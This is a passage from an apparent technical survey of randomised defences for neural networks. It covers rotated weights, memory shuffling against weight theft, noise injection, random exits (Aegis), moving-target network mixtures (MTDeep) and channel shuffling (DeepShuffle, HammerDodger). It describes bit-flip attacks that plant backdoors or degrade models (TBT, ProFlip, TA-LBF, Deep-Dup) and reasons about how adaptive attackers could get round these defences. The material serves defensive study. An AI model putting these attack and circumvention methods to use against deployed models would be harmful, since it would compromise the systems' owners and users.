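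For a layer that computes XW from the inputs X and the weights W, they use a matrix Q that satisfies QQᵀ = I:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The defender stores QᵀW instead of W, and the program applies Q to the inputs while the model runs. Q spreads each large input over many positions by repeatedly combining two values a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Each round doubles the number of positions that carry part of the input and divides the size of each part by √2. After eight rounds, an input of 6 is spread over 256 positions and contributes 0.375 to each, so a flip in any one weight does much less damage.

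The two sides of the equation are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding the new weights to 8 bits can change the output slightly. Unlike a reordering of neurons, this rotation must happen while the model runs. It mixes the values of different neurons, so the defender cannot move it past the non-linear step and merge it into another layer's weights.

Liu and Chen choose the amount of mixing by measuring the model's inputs on sample text. The only random element is a pattern of plus and minus signs, which comes from a fixed seed and does not affect how widely an input spreads. The strongest attacker they consider knows the complete configuration. *Rotated Robustness* makes the model less sensitive to bit flips, but the attacker's knowledge stays accurate because nothing changes after deployment.

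### Shuffling memory to prevent theft

Rearranging memory can also make a model harder to copy. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) considers attackers who can read a graphics processor's raw memory, or the data travelling to it, but not the records of which piece belongs where. With ordinary software, attackers have almost no need for these records, because the software loads the layers in order and stores each one in neighbouring blocks of memory.

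CloakLM loads the layers in a random order when the service starts. It also moves the 2-megabyte physical memory pages that hold the weights, both at start-up and periodically afterwards. The program keeps using the same virtual addresses, and the host computer, which Jain and colleagues assume is secure, holds the map from these addresses to the physical pages. They reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model from a memory dump in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time with it.

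These moves also change which memory cells hold a given weight, but CloakLM was not designed to stop bit flips. The weights keep their positions within each page, as they do under ordinary ASLR.

### Adding noise at each run

Unlike the rearrangements above, adding noise can also hinder manipulated inputs. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, examined three versions of this idea, two of which go back to a 2014 proposal by Gu and Rigazio. One adds noise to the input, another to the weights and a third to both. For every input value xᵢ or weight wⱼ that the chosen version affects, the program computes

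xᵢ′ = xᵢ + εᵢ and wⱼ′ = wⱼ + εⱼ

It draws each ε separately from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, with new values for every input. Gu and Rigazio did not specify whether the noise in the hidden layers should be added to the weights or to the activations, the values that pass between layers. Potdevin and colleagues chose the weights, partly because this was easy to implement.

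The noise is meant to disturb the attacker's small, carefully calculated changes while leaving the picture recognisable. The attacker may know the network and its weights but not the random seed, so cannot tell exactly which version of the network will process the input. Potdevin and colleagues compare this with the diversity that ASLR creates among computers. They call a defence robust if a manipulated input fools only a small share of its installations, each of which has its own seed.

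The difficulty lies in choosing σ. Noise on many weights adds up, and a neuron with the inputs a₁ to aₙ receives total noise with a standard deviation of

σ√(a₁² + … + aₙ²)

With 100 inputs of 1 and a σ of 0.05, the combined weight noise in a neuron's sum has a standard deviation of 0.5, ten times that of the noise on a single weight. σ must be large enough to hinder the attacker without ruining accuracy on ordinary inputs. Potdevin and colleagues used the same σ for the input and every weight, although some parts of a network may tolerate more noise than others.

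### Sampling weights with a trained spread

Ma, Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (2023), let training set the amount of randomness. Their method, Constrained Trainable Random Weight (CTRW), adds a set of random weights to one layer. The network multiplies each input value of that layer by its own random weight:

W = μ + δσ

Here μ is the weight's average value and σ is its spread. The network draws δ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 each time it processes an input. Once δ is drawn, raising μ by some amount raises W by the same amount, and raising σ by that amount changes W by δ times as much, so training can adjust both μ and σ.

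During training, the program draws one set of random weights and creates manipulated images that fool the network with those weights. It then draws a second set and trains the network to classify the same images correctly. This imitates real use, where an attacker can design an image using one draw but the network classifies it using another.

Ma and colleagues found that, without a constraint, training shrank σ almost to zero for most of the random weights, which turned them into ordinary fixed ones. They therefore set a lower bound on the sum of all the σ values. Whenever the sum falls below the bound, the program raises the individual values to make up the difference.

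They derive the bound from how an attacker uses gradients to decide which way to change an image. Because the layer multiplies its input by W, the gradient passing back through it is also multiplied by W. Two draws therefore mislead the attacker only if they point in different directions, which Ma and colleagues measure by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. If all the random weights share the same μ and σ and there are many of them, the cosine is approximately

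μ² / (μ² + σ²)

This is 0.99 with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, so the attacker's calculation carries over almost perfectly to the next draw. With σ = 3 it falls to 0.1.

The formal guarantee is weak. Ma and colleagues prove that a pair of draws falls below their chosen similarity limit with a probability that is just under one half for their settings. In their tests, the share of pairs that did so was slightly lower, at 46% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 41% for one trained on CIFAR-100. Without the lower bound, no pair fell below the limit.

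An upper bound protects ordinary accuracy. To estimate it, Ma and colleagues traced the random spread through the later layers and calculated how large it could be before it was likely to change the final output by more than a small amount. For CIFAR-10, they set the lower bound on the sum at 1,000 and estimated the upper bound at about 2,400. The best value they tried was 2,048. Their published training procedure enforces only the lower bound.

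The random weights worked best on the input side of the first convolutional layer. Putting them on both the input and output sides of that layer reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 83.7% to 72.7%.

CTRW and noise injection give little protection against bit flips because the stored numbers stay in the same place in memory. In CTRW, an attacker who corrupts μ shifts every later draw by the same amount. With noise injection, flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit weight with a scale of 0.01 changes the weight by 1.28, which is too much for noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to hide or undo.

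## What probability and game theory predict

Simple probability limits what any random defence can achieve. Calculating these limits requires only the attacker's chance of success on a single try and some assumptions about what happens after a failure.

### Guessing a secret position

A layer with 64 channels has 64! possible orders, but an attacker who flips a bit at a fixed place in memory still has a 1 in 64 chance of hitting the one channel that matters.

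Suppose the target is equally likely to be in any of N places, and the attacker can tell whether a try has worked. If the secret stays fixed, the attacker tries each place once. The target is equally likely to turn up on the first try, the second or any later one, so the average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

If the defender redraws the secret after every try, the attacker no longer benefits from ruling out places. Each try has a 1/N chance of success, so the average number of tries rises to N. For 64 channels, that is 64 tries, compared with 32.5 for a fixed secret. Redrawing therefore at most about doubles the attacker's work, the same effect as adding one random bit to the secret.

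Redrawing the secret helps less when an attacker can succeed by hitting any of several targets. If m of N channels are acceptable, the attacker needs an average of (N + 1)/(m + 1) tries against a fixed secret and N/m against a redrawn one. With 8 acceptable channels out of 64, the averages are 7.2 and 8 tries.

Redrawing can even help an attacker who cannot choose where to strike. Suppose only one weak memory cell is usable. Under a fixed shuffle, the wanted channel has a 1 in 64 chance of being on that cell, and its position never changes. Each reshuffle gives the attacker a new chance, and over 64 random orders the channel lands on the weak cell at least once with a probability of 63.5%.

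### When it helps to move again

Evans and colleagues asked what redrawing adds to a defence that is already random. They divided attacks into five classes, each with a rough counterpart among attacks on a network with shuffled channels.

| Class of attack | Benefit of redrawing | Counterpart for a shuffled network |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention: use something the defence does not change | None | A manipulated image that fools the network in any order |
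| Deputy: get the program to apply the random change to the attacker's data | None | A backdoor from training, which the program shuffles along with the other weights |
| Brute force and entropy reduction: guess, or make many guesses count as right | At most doubles the expected time | Flips at random places, or a goal that any of several channels will serve |
| Probing: learn the secret, then strike | Some, if redraws are very frequent | Finding an important weight, then moving it onto a weak cell |
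| Incremental: learn the secret in many small steps | Possibly large | Deep-Dup's search through many moments of disturbance |

In ordinary software, a probing attacker can automatically turn a leaked address into an attack, so the defender has only about two network round trips to move. Rowhammer can take dozens of seconds to set up, so HammerDodger's one-second interval may be short enough to defend against it, but that interval would be far too long for a web server.

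The case for redrawing is strongest against incremental attacks. Evans and colleagues give the example of a four-byte key, where each byte has 256 possible values. An attacker who can confirm each byte before moving to the next needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses, whereas one who must guess all four at once could need up to 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion.

Now suppose the defender changes the key after every 100 probes. The attacker tries the values of each byte in order and wins a round only if all four correct values come up within those 100 probes. This happens for 3,921,225 keys, about 0.09% of the total. The attacker's chance of winning within the first 1,000 probes falls from near certainty to about 0.9%. If the key changes after every four probes, the attacker has to guess all four bytes correctly in a row, a 1 in 4.3 billion chance per round.

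Redrawing the key less often only delays a patient attacker. If the key changes every 100 probes, the attacker's chance of success reaches 90% after about 250,000 probes. Evans and colleagues therefore consider intervals of 50 or 100 probes ineffective, but they also think that redrawing after every 4 or 25 network messages would put too much load on most servers.

Probability and game theory suggest redrawing the network's random components at fixed times and also after suspicious events, such as crashes. Misplaced bit flips rarely cause such events in a neural network, so its defender has to rely on a timer or regular tests.

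Combining two random changes also makes guessing harder. If a defence shuffles 64 channels and rotates the bits of each 8-bit weight, the highest bit of a target weight could be in any of 64 × 8 = 512 places. This figure applies only if the attacker has to guess the channel position and the rotation together. An attacker who could check them separately would need at most 64 + 8 = 72 tries.

### Repeated tries

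If each try succeeds with a chance of p, independently of the others, then n tries all fail with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.2, the chance of at least one success is 20% for one try, 67% for five and 89% for ten. A defence that stops four attacks out of five may therefore give little protection when the attacker needs only one success and can retry without penalty.

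Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage an attacker gains by retrying the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They compare a classifier that draws new random numbers for every input with one that draws them once and reuses them. Both may be equally accurate on a single try, but if the first classifies a manipulated image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N, while the second gives the same answer every time. The paper also demonstrates the effect on ordinary test images by classifying each one repeatedly with a defence that adds fresh random noise each time.

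The formula applies only if the tries are independent, and that depends on how often the defence redraws. Aegis makes a new draw for every input, so submitting the same image again is a new try. If a shuffle changes once a second, all tries within that second face the same order. If the defence draws only at installation, repeating the same attack on that installation achieves nothing, but the attacker can try a different installation.

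Predicting what a persistent attacker could achieve requires the success rate for each image, not just the average. If every image has a 20% chance, ten independent tries raise the overall success rate to 89%, the highest possible result for an average of 20%. If half the images have a 40% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 20%, but ten tries raise the overall rate to just under 50%. If the attack always succeeds on one image in five and never on the rest, the rate stays at 20% no matter how often the attacker tries.

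Failed tries may also carry a risk. Suppose the defender notices each failure with a chance of c and then shuts the attacker out. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p)c)

An attacker can keep trying until the defender notices a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the attacker's overall chance of success is 71% when the defender notices one failure in ten, and 33% when the defender notices half of them. If the defender notices every failure, the attacker gets only one try, so the chance is 20%.

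In a bit-flip attack, how much a failure hurts the attacker depends on the stage. Flipping the wrong weight takes time and leaves damage that a test may reveal. Once the attacker has installed a backdoor, however, sending another image with the trigger takes almost no effort, and if the attacker guesses the wrong exit, the output may look like an ordinary answer. Random exits are weakest at this second stage. They do more against attackers who want to ruin accuracy in general, because they must succeed on many inputs, not just one.

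### Which exit answers

Aegis picks exits with equal probability, but some supply the prediction more often than others. Suppose a network has ten exits, including the final layer, and Aegis picks three for each input, which gives 120 possible combinations. If every exit is confident about an image, the earliest of the three supplies the prediction. That exit is among the last five only if all three are, which happens in 10 combinations, or about 8%. If no exit is confident, the deepest of the three supplies the prediction, and it is among the last five in 110 combinations, or about 92%.

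Wang and colleagues aim for an even spread over the exits, but that spread can combine easy images that usually leave early with hard ones that usually leave late. An attacker targeting one image cares only about where that image leaves. If every exit is confident about it, exit 1 answers 30% of the time and the first three exits together answer 71%. Corrupting those three exits would then affect far more than the 30% of answers that an even spread suggests, provided they remain confident.

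A fault in the main network just before a given exit can affect that exit and all later ones. For each fault position, the table gives the chance, from the same calculation, that an affected exit answers. This assumes the fault does not change which exits are confident.

| Fault just before exit | Every exit confident | No exit confident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | 29% | 99% |
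| 6 | 8% | 92% |
| 8 | 1% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 30% |

These are upper limits on the damage, because an affected exit may still give the right answer. But random exits protect uncertain images much less, because these tend to travel deep into the network and pass more possible faults.

The first row shows the limit of the whole approach, because randomly choosing an exit cannot avoid a fault that comes before all of them. Adding exits raises the number of flips needed only if the attacker has to corrupt each exit separately, as in the adapted version of TBT. A single early fault can affect every exit, which Abumandour and colleagues later exploited in an attack on Aegis.

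### Choosing a network as a game

A defender could avoid this problem by choosing among whole networks, because separate networks do not share their early layers. Game theory applies here because the best way to choose depends on what the attacker will do, which in turn depends on how the defender chooses.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model attacks with manipulated inputs as a zero-sum game between attacker and defender, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that if neither side uses chance, the game has no equilibrium, so at least one side can always do better by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. They also show that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one.

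*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) uses a simple example to show why randomness can help against people who change their data to get a favourable decision. In its example, two decision rules are equally good, and nobody who ought to be rejected can cheat both at once. If the system picks one of the rules at random with equal chances, a cheater has to prepare for one of them and succeeds only half the time.

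Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) applied this idea to neural networks in *MTDeep* and called it a moving target defence. MTDeep keeps several networks trained for the same task and picks one at random for each image. Its probabilities form a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among options by chance. Sengupta and colleagues calculate them by solving a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after learning it. The defender goes first because an attacker can observe the system and work out how often it uses each network.

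The defender has two kinds of users, legitimate ones and attackers, and α is the probability that a user is an attacker. Let xₙ be the probability of choosing network n, aₙ its accuracy on ordinary images, and eₙ,ᵤ its fooling rate under attack u, meaning the percentage of images it misclassifies. Since the attacker picks the attack that does the most damage, the defender chooses the probabilities that maximise

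(1 − α) Σₙ xₙaₙ + α minᵤ Σₙ xₙ(100 − eₙ,ᵤ)

If α = 0, the best choice is always the most accurate network. As α grows, it becomes worthwhile to include less accurate networks that fail under different attacks.

### A worked example with two networks

Sengupta and colleagues trained several networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, including a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which consists of dense layers. They attacked each of these two with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. The table shows each network's accuracy under both attacks.

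| Network that answers | Attack made for the convolutional network | Attack made for the perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 11.63% | 47.54% |
| Perceptron | 36.37% | 1.96% |

A defender who always uses the convolutional network gets an accuracy of 11.63%, because the attacker will choose the first attack. Always using the perceptron gives 1.96%. Now let x be the probability of using the convolutional network. The expected accuracy is

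- 36.37 − 24.74x under the first attack
- 1.96 + 45.58x under the second

Raising x makes the first attack more effective and the second less effective. The defender does best at x = 0.49, where the two attacks are equally effective. Accuracy is then about 24% under either attack, twice that of the better network alone.

The improvement depends on each attack working less well on the other network. If the attacker found a third attack that left both networks with an accuracy of 12%, every mixture would also have an accuracy of 12%. The calculation covers only the attacks in the table, and an attacker who knows all the networks can try to design one image that fools them all.

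### Differential immunity

Sengupta and colleagues measure how differently a set of networks responds to attacks by its differential immunity:

δ = minᵤ (maxₙ eₙ,ᵤ − minₙ eₙ,ᵤ + 1) / (maxₙ eₙ,ᵤ + 1)

For each attack, the formula compares the network that the attack fools most often with the one it fools least often. It then takes the lowest result over all attacks, since the attacker will look for an attack that works on every network. The added 1s prevent division by zero. A δ near 0 means that some attack is highly effective against all the networks, while a δ of 1 means that every attack leaves at least one network unharmed.

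In the example, the attack made for the convolutional network has fooling rates of 88.37% and 63.63%, which gives (24.74 + 1)/89.37 = 0.29. The other attack gives 0.47, so δ is the smaller value, 0.29.

A high δ does not guarantee a good defence, because the formula uses only the highest and lowest rates at which each attack fools the networks. Suppose there are ten networks and ten attacks, and each attack fools nine networks 90% of the time but never fools the tenth, which is different for each attack. δ is then 1, its maximum, yet the best mixture, which uses each network a tenth of the time, is only 19% accurate, compared with 10% for a single network. A defender has to solve the game itself to find out how accurate a mixture will be.

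### MTDeep's reported results

Sengupta and colleagues posted *MTDeep* in May 2017 and revised it in September 2017 and August 2019. The 2017 results are mainly of historical interest because the attacks were simple and each targeted a single network.

On MNIST, they added a third network, built from recurrent layers, to the two in the example. When every user was an attacker, the optimal mixture misclassified about 70% of the images, compared with 76% when choosing among the three networks with equal probability and 88% for the best single network. The optimal mixture used the recurrent network about two-thirds of the time and the perceptron 6% of the time.

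The ImageNet experiment, on a large collection of photographs, used six well-known networks and universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools a particular network when added to almost any image. The six networks had a differential immunity of 0.34. The optimal mixture was 42% accurate under attack, compared with 22% for the best single network reported. This mixture left out two of the six networks, including VGG-16. The attack made for VGG-16 also fooled its close relative VGG-19 73.5% of the time, but fooled GoogLeNet, which has a different design, only 39.2% of the time. Adding similar networks therefore does little to strengthen a moving target defence.

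Choosing among networks with equal probability can be worse than always using one network. After Sengupta and colleagues trained the three MNIST networks on manipulated images, the convolutional network alone misclassified 20% of images under the most damaging attack. Choosing evenly raised this to about 23%, because it often selected weaker networks. The paper reports a 24% error for MTDeep, but the payoffs in its table imply 16% for the optimal mixture, which uses the convolutional network about 60% of the time and the perceptron for the rest. The optimal mixture cannot do worse than the best single network against the listed attacks, since always using that network is one of the options. However, the most damaging attack was tested on only 20 images, so the difference between 16% and 20% is less than one image.

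All these figures are for a single try per image. If the attacker can retry without limit and a new network is drawn each time, an image that fools any network in the mixture eventually succeeds. In the two-network example, the attack made for the perceptron fools that network on 98% of images, so a persistent attacker would succeed on at least 98%. The convolutional network alone would limit the same attacker to 88%. Pinot and colleagues can recommend randomness while Lucas and colleagues warn against it because a mixture can improve the average result of single tries and still be as weak as its weakest network against repeated tries.

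## Experiments with simulated bit flips

The success rates used in such calculations have to come from experiments, and researchers usually simulate the attack in software. They choose the bits that an attacker would flip, change them in a copy of the network and measure how the damaged copy classifies test images. This is much faster than hammering real memory, so they can try many networks and attacks. However, the simulated attacker can flip any bit, which is not possible in a real memory chip.

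### Aegis against the standard attacks

Wang and colleagues tested Aegis on two image classifiers, ResNet-32 and VGG-16. They trained each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which gave eight networks to protect. Three targeted attacks could each flip up to 50 bits:

- **TBT** installs a backdoor by flipping bits in the final layer.
- **ProFlip** also installs a backdoor but can flip bits in any layer.
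- **TA-LBF** changes the answer for one chosen image and needs no trigger. It treats each bit of the final layer's weights as a variable that can be 0 or 1, and looks for a small set of changes that gives this image the wrong label but leaves other answers alone.

For the two backdoor attacks, the success rate is the share of images with the trigger that receive the target label. The trigger covers just under a tenth of the image. For TA-LBF, Wang and colleagues picked 1,000 images, assigned each a wrong label and counted how often the attack produced that label.

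The experiments compared Aegis with undefended networks and with shallow-deep networks, which have the same internal classifiers but fixed exits. The adaptive attacks take every internal classifier into account when searching for bits to flip. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the eight networks.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed exits | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 64–100% | 9–66% | 10–36% |
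| TA-LBF | 52–100% | 0.3–71% | 0.3–20% |
| ProFlip | 77–99% | 20–75% | 16–34% |
| Adaptive TBT | – | 35–96% | 27–58% |
| Adaptive TA-LBF | – | 78–100% | 10–61% |
| Adaptive ProFlip | – | 58–92% | 26–44% |

Fixed exits alone protected considerably against the standard versions of TBT and TA-LBF. Both attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on average against undefended networks, but fixed exits reduced this to 38% for TBT and 26% for TA-LBF. Aegis reduced these averages further, to 17% and 10%.

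In four of these 16 comparisons, fixed exits did slightly better than Aegis. With VGG-16 on STL-10, for example, TA-LBF succeeded on 0.3% of images with fixed exits and on 2.0% with Aegis. Both attacks damage only the final layer, and Aegis's random choice of exit sometimes sends an image there that would otherwise have exited earlier.

Wang and colleagues also tested binarised networks, whose weights can only be −1 or +1. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (2020) proposed training networks with such weights to resist untargeted attacks, because no flip can then produce an extreme weight. An untargeted attack on such a network may need 40 to 300 times as many flips.

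Binarisation often made targeted attacks easier, however. TA-LBF succeeded on at least 98% of images in all eight binarised networks, and TBT's success rate for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 rose from 71% to 90%. One possible reason is that a binary weight occupies a single bit, so one flip always changes it to the opposite value, while setting an 8-bit weight to a particular value can take several flips. A version that also binarises the activations did better against TBT on most of the networks, but TA-LBF still succeeded on at least 91% of images.

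### What the random draw adds

Fixed exits lost most of their protective value once the attacker took them into account. TBT's average success rate against them rose to 72%, and TA-LBF's rose to 93%, which is higher than its rate against undefended networks. Against Aegis, the adaptive versions of TBT and TA-LBF succeeded 41% and 31% of the time, respectively.

The difference comes from how predictable the exits are. In the CIFAR-100 VGG-16 network with fixed exits, more than 75% of images left at three exits, so the attacker could concentrate on those. Aegis spread the images much more evenly across exits. Flipping bits with TA-LBF barely changed either distribution.

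Unlike the fixed-exit networks, Aegis chooses its exits at random and trains its internal classifiers on simulated damage. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues ran ProFlip against networks with random exits but without this training. The table gives the average success rate over the eight networks.

| Attack | Fixed exits | Random exits only | Random exits and training on damage |
|---|---|---|---|
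| ProFlip | 53% | 29% | 22% |
| Adaptive ProFlip | 75% | 46% | 37% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing exits at random, which lowered the average by 24 percentage points for the standard attack and 29 for the adaptive one. The training lowered it by another 7 and 9 points, respectively. Against the adaptive attack, random exits did better than fixed ones on all eight networks even without the training. This is the clearest evidence that unpredictability itself helps, beyond the benefit of having more exits.

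Aegis's protection is far from complete. On average across the networks, it cut the success rates of the standard attacks by a factor of 4 to 8.5, but those of the adaptive attacks by a factor of only 2 to 2.6. Wang and colleagues write that the success rate of adaptive TBT stayed below 40% "in most cases", but it did so for only four of the eight networks.

### How strong the adaptive attacks were

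On Tiny ImageNet, adaptive TA-LBF did worse against Aegis than the standard version. It succeeded on 16% of images instead of 20% for ResNet-32, and on 15% instead of 17% for VGG-16. An attacker who knew about the defence could therefore have done better by using the standard attack.

Trying to corrupt every exit probably weakens the adaptive versions of TBT and TA-LBF. VGG-16 has about 15 exits in these tests, so 50 flips allow only about three per exit. The attacker might do better by concentrating on the earliest exits, because Aegis stops at the first randomly selected exit that gives a confident prediction.

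If ten flips are enough to make an exit confidently give the target label, fifty could corrupt the first five of the 15 exits. With q = 3, 335 of the 455 possible draws (74%) include at least one of those five. In each of these draws, a corrupted exit comes first and ends the computation. Wang and colleagues did not test this attack, and it may need more than ten flips per exit. But if it worked, it would succeed more often than any adaptive attack they tested.

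They also did not test an attacker who submits the same image several times, so all these success rates are for a single try.

Moderate changes to the settings had little effect on the results. When Wang and colleagues varied τ between 0.93 and 0.97 and q between 2 and 4 for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the success rates changed by at most about two percentage points.

### More flips and earlier layers

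Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 500 flips for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. The standard versions of TBT and TA-LBF still succeeded less than 13% of the time under Aegis, because extra flips in the final layer don't affect images that exit before it. ProFlip, which can flip bits in any layer, reached 58% against Aegis, compared with almost 100% against fixed exits with 200 to 300 flips. The adaptive attacks also did worse against Aegis than against fixed exits at every number of flips tested.

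Wang and colleagues tested damage to the first layers, on which almost every exit depends, by restricting adaptive ProFlip to the first three hidden layers. The restricted attack had a higher success rate than the unrestricted version on six of the eight networks. For VGG-16 on STL-10, the rate rose from 35% to 52%. Wang and colleagues still concluded that the restricted attack was not an effective way around Aegis.

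Their main argument against this attack is that it also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, by 6 to 28 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the original ProFlip. A loss of 28 points would be hard to miss, but in three of the four VGG-16 networks the loss was only about 9 or 10 points. The owner of a network in service may not notice a loss of that size without regularly testing the network on labelled images.

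Wang and colleagues designed Aegis for targeted attacks, but they also tried the untargeted attack by Rakin and colleagues and counted the bit flips needed to reduce each network to random guessing.

| Image set | ResNet-32, no defence | ResNet-32, Aegis | VGG-16, no defence | VGG-16, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 96 | 24 | 74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 269 | 39 | 79 |
| STL-10 | 13 | 39 | 117 | 3,068 |
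| Tiny ImageNet | 17 | 64 | 68 | 143 |

The number of bit flips needed to make a network fail rose by a factor of 38 in the best case, but for six of the eight networks it rose only by a factor of two to five. ResNet-32 on STL-10 failed after 39 flips, which is within the limit of 50 that Wang and colleagues used in their main tests.

### A student study of Aegis on easy images

Saragih and colleagues examined Aegis on MNIST's handwritten digits for a course at the University of Toronto. The exits were concentrated in the early layers, particularly in ResNet-32. The group attributes this to the exit rule, which favours the earliest confident exit. Early exits often have low confidence on difficult images, which pushes more images to later exits, but they are usually confident on digits because digits are so easy, so fewer images go further.

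An attacker who knows that a network handles easy images could therefore target its early exits. Saragih and colleagues did not test this attack. A defender could reduce the bunching by lowering q, but more answers would then come from classifiers with low confidence.

To test whether training on simulated damage is the best way to prepare the internal classifiers, the students also compared it with data augmentation, a common technique that trains a network on altered copies of its images. The alterations included rotating, shifting, resizing and blurring the digits, and erasing random patches. The students then attacked each network with ProFlip, again with 50 flips.

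| Network | No special training | Training on simulated damage | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, trained on MNIST | 34.9% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| VGG-16, trained on MNIST | 11.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-32, trained on CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10 | 15.2% | 14.4% | 10.6% |

In the last two rows, the original network learned from CIFAR-10, and only the internal classifiers learned from MNIST.

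In all four groups, ProFlip had a lower success rate against classifiers trained with data augmentation than against those trained on simulated damage. Saragih and colleagues suggest that altered images teach the classifiers more general features, which also help against an unfamiliar attack. Erasing patches may have helped more directly, because it teaches a classifier not to rely on any one part of the image, and ProFlip's trigger covers only part of the image.

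As a side effect, training on simulated damage lowered accuracy on rotated, blurred or otherwise distorted digits in three of the four groups, compared with no special training. For ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on these digits was 61% instead of 70%.

These results are only suggestive. The study was coursework, used a single easy set of test images and tried only one bit-flip attack, the non-adaptive version of ProFlip. It gives one figure for each network, and three of the four differences between the two kinds of training are below four percentage points. Still, the results raise the possibility that a more familiar technique that needs less computation could replace one of the two components of Aegis.

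### DeepShuffle against a patient search

Defences that shuffle weights are tested differently, because they are meant to make the attacker hit the wrong weights. Luo and colleagues tested DeepShuffle against Deep-Dup, which corrupts weights on their way to the chip. They used a development board with an FPGA similar to those in commercial clouds. In each round, the attacker tries a disturbance at several different moments and keeps the most damaging one.

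The table shows the accuracy of each network before the attack and after the stated number of rounds. The first two networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the others classify ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Before the attack | No defence | DeepShuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.1% | 12.0% after 241 rounds | 72.8% after 1,000 |
| ResNet-20 | 90.8% | 11.8% after 68 | 11.8% after 456 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 0.2% after 213 | 6.8% after 1,000 |
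| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.5% after 374 | 60.7% after 1,000 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.1% | 0.1% after 2 | 1.9% after 20 |

DeepShuffle kept only VGG-11 and ResNet-50 usable. ResNet-18 was right only 6.8% of the time after 1,000 rounds, which is too low for practical use, though Luo and colleagues count it as successfully defended because its accuracy had not fallen to the level of the undefended network. For the three networks that failed, the defence only delayed the attack. MobileNet-V2, a compact design for phones, was so fragile that it lasted only 20 rounds even with a tenfold delay.

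The defence worked better against an attack aimed at one category. Without the defence, Deep-Dup reduced VGG-11's accuracy on pictures of ships from 93% to 2% in 434 rounds. With it, the network still recognised 95% of ships after 1,000 rounds. ResNet-20 again did worse, recognising 70%.

DeepShuffle also slowed an attack on a speech network. In a test on recordings of 35 spoken commands, the attacker needed 351 rounds to reduce the network's accuracy to chance, compared with 49 without the defence.

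Luo and colleagues assumed an adaptive attacker who knows how the defence works and responds by trying more candidates in each round. They measured how many rounds this attacker needed to reduce ResNet-20's accuracy to roughly the level of guessing.

| Candidates | Rounds, no defence | Rounds, DeepShuffle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 456 | 6.7 times |
| 20 | 16 | 193 | 12.1 times |
| 100 | 11 | 112 | 10.2 times |
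| 500 | 7 | 106 | 15.1 times |

The attacker succeeded every time, but at a higher price. To compare candidates, the search has to run test images through the network, which takes

candidates × 4 × rounds × test images

inferences, where 4 is the number of variations it tries for each candidate. With 128 test images, the cheapest successful attack in the table took about 164,000 inferences without the defence and 1.17 million with it, or seven times as many.

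This could be a serious obstacle in practice. ResNet-18 takes about half a second per inference on this hardware, so the 1,000 rounds in the earlier test would take more than seven days. The 213 rounds that ruined the undefended network would take about a day and a half.

DeepShuffle slows the attacker more when it changes the order more often. With 20 candidates per round, the attacker needed 193 rounds when DeepShuffle reshuffled for every inference, 93 when it reshuffled for every second inference and 73 for every fifth, compared with 16 without any defence. This fits the theory that redrawing helps most against attackers who learn in many small steps, and that the benefit shrinks as they get more measurements between draws.

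DeepShuffle reorders channels within each layer but leaves the layers in the same order, which a more inventive attacker might exploit. When Luo and colleagues attacked the layers of ResNet-20 one at a time, accuracy stayed at 60% or more after 400 rounds for layers 10 to 18, but the first four layers and the last one were less well protected. They believe a Deep-Dup attacker could not target a particular layer without knowing the network's architecture. However, many services use well-known architectures, so this requirement may not protect them.

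The paper's reviewers also pointed out that the defence weakens as the attacker puts in more effort. Luo and colleagues agreed, and replied that a moving target defence is meant to make attacks harder and less likely to succeed.

### Flips prepared for another order

Gongye and colleagues tested HammerDodger on three networks: ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. For each, they used the search by Rakin and colleagues to prepare 20 sets of flips that would reduce the unshuffled network's accuracy to chance. They then generated 4,000 random channel orders and measured the damage the flips did to the shuffled networks.

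In an earlier trial with ResNet-20, ten well-chosen bit flips reduced accuracy from 92.6% to about 10%, while random flips hardly affected it. The trial showed why shuffling, which misdirects an attacker's flips, should help. In the main tests, shuffling kept average accuracy high, but the worst results were much lower because some misdirected flips hit important weights by chance.

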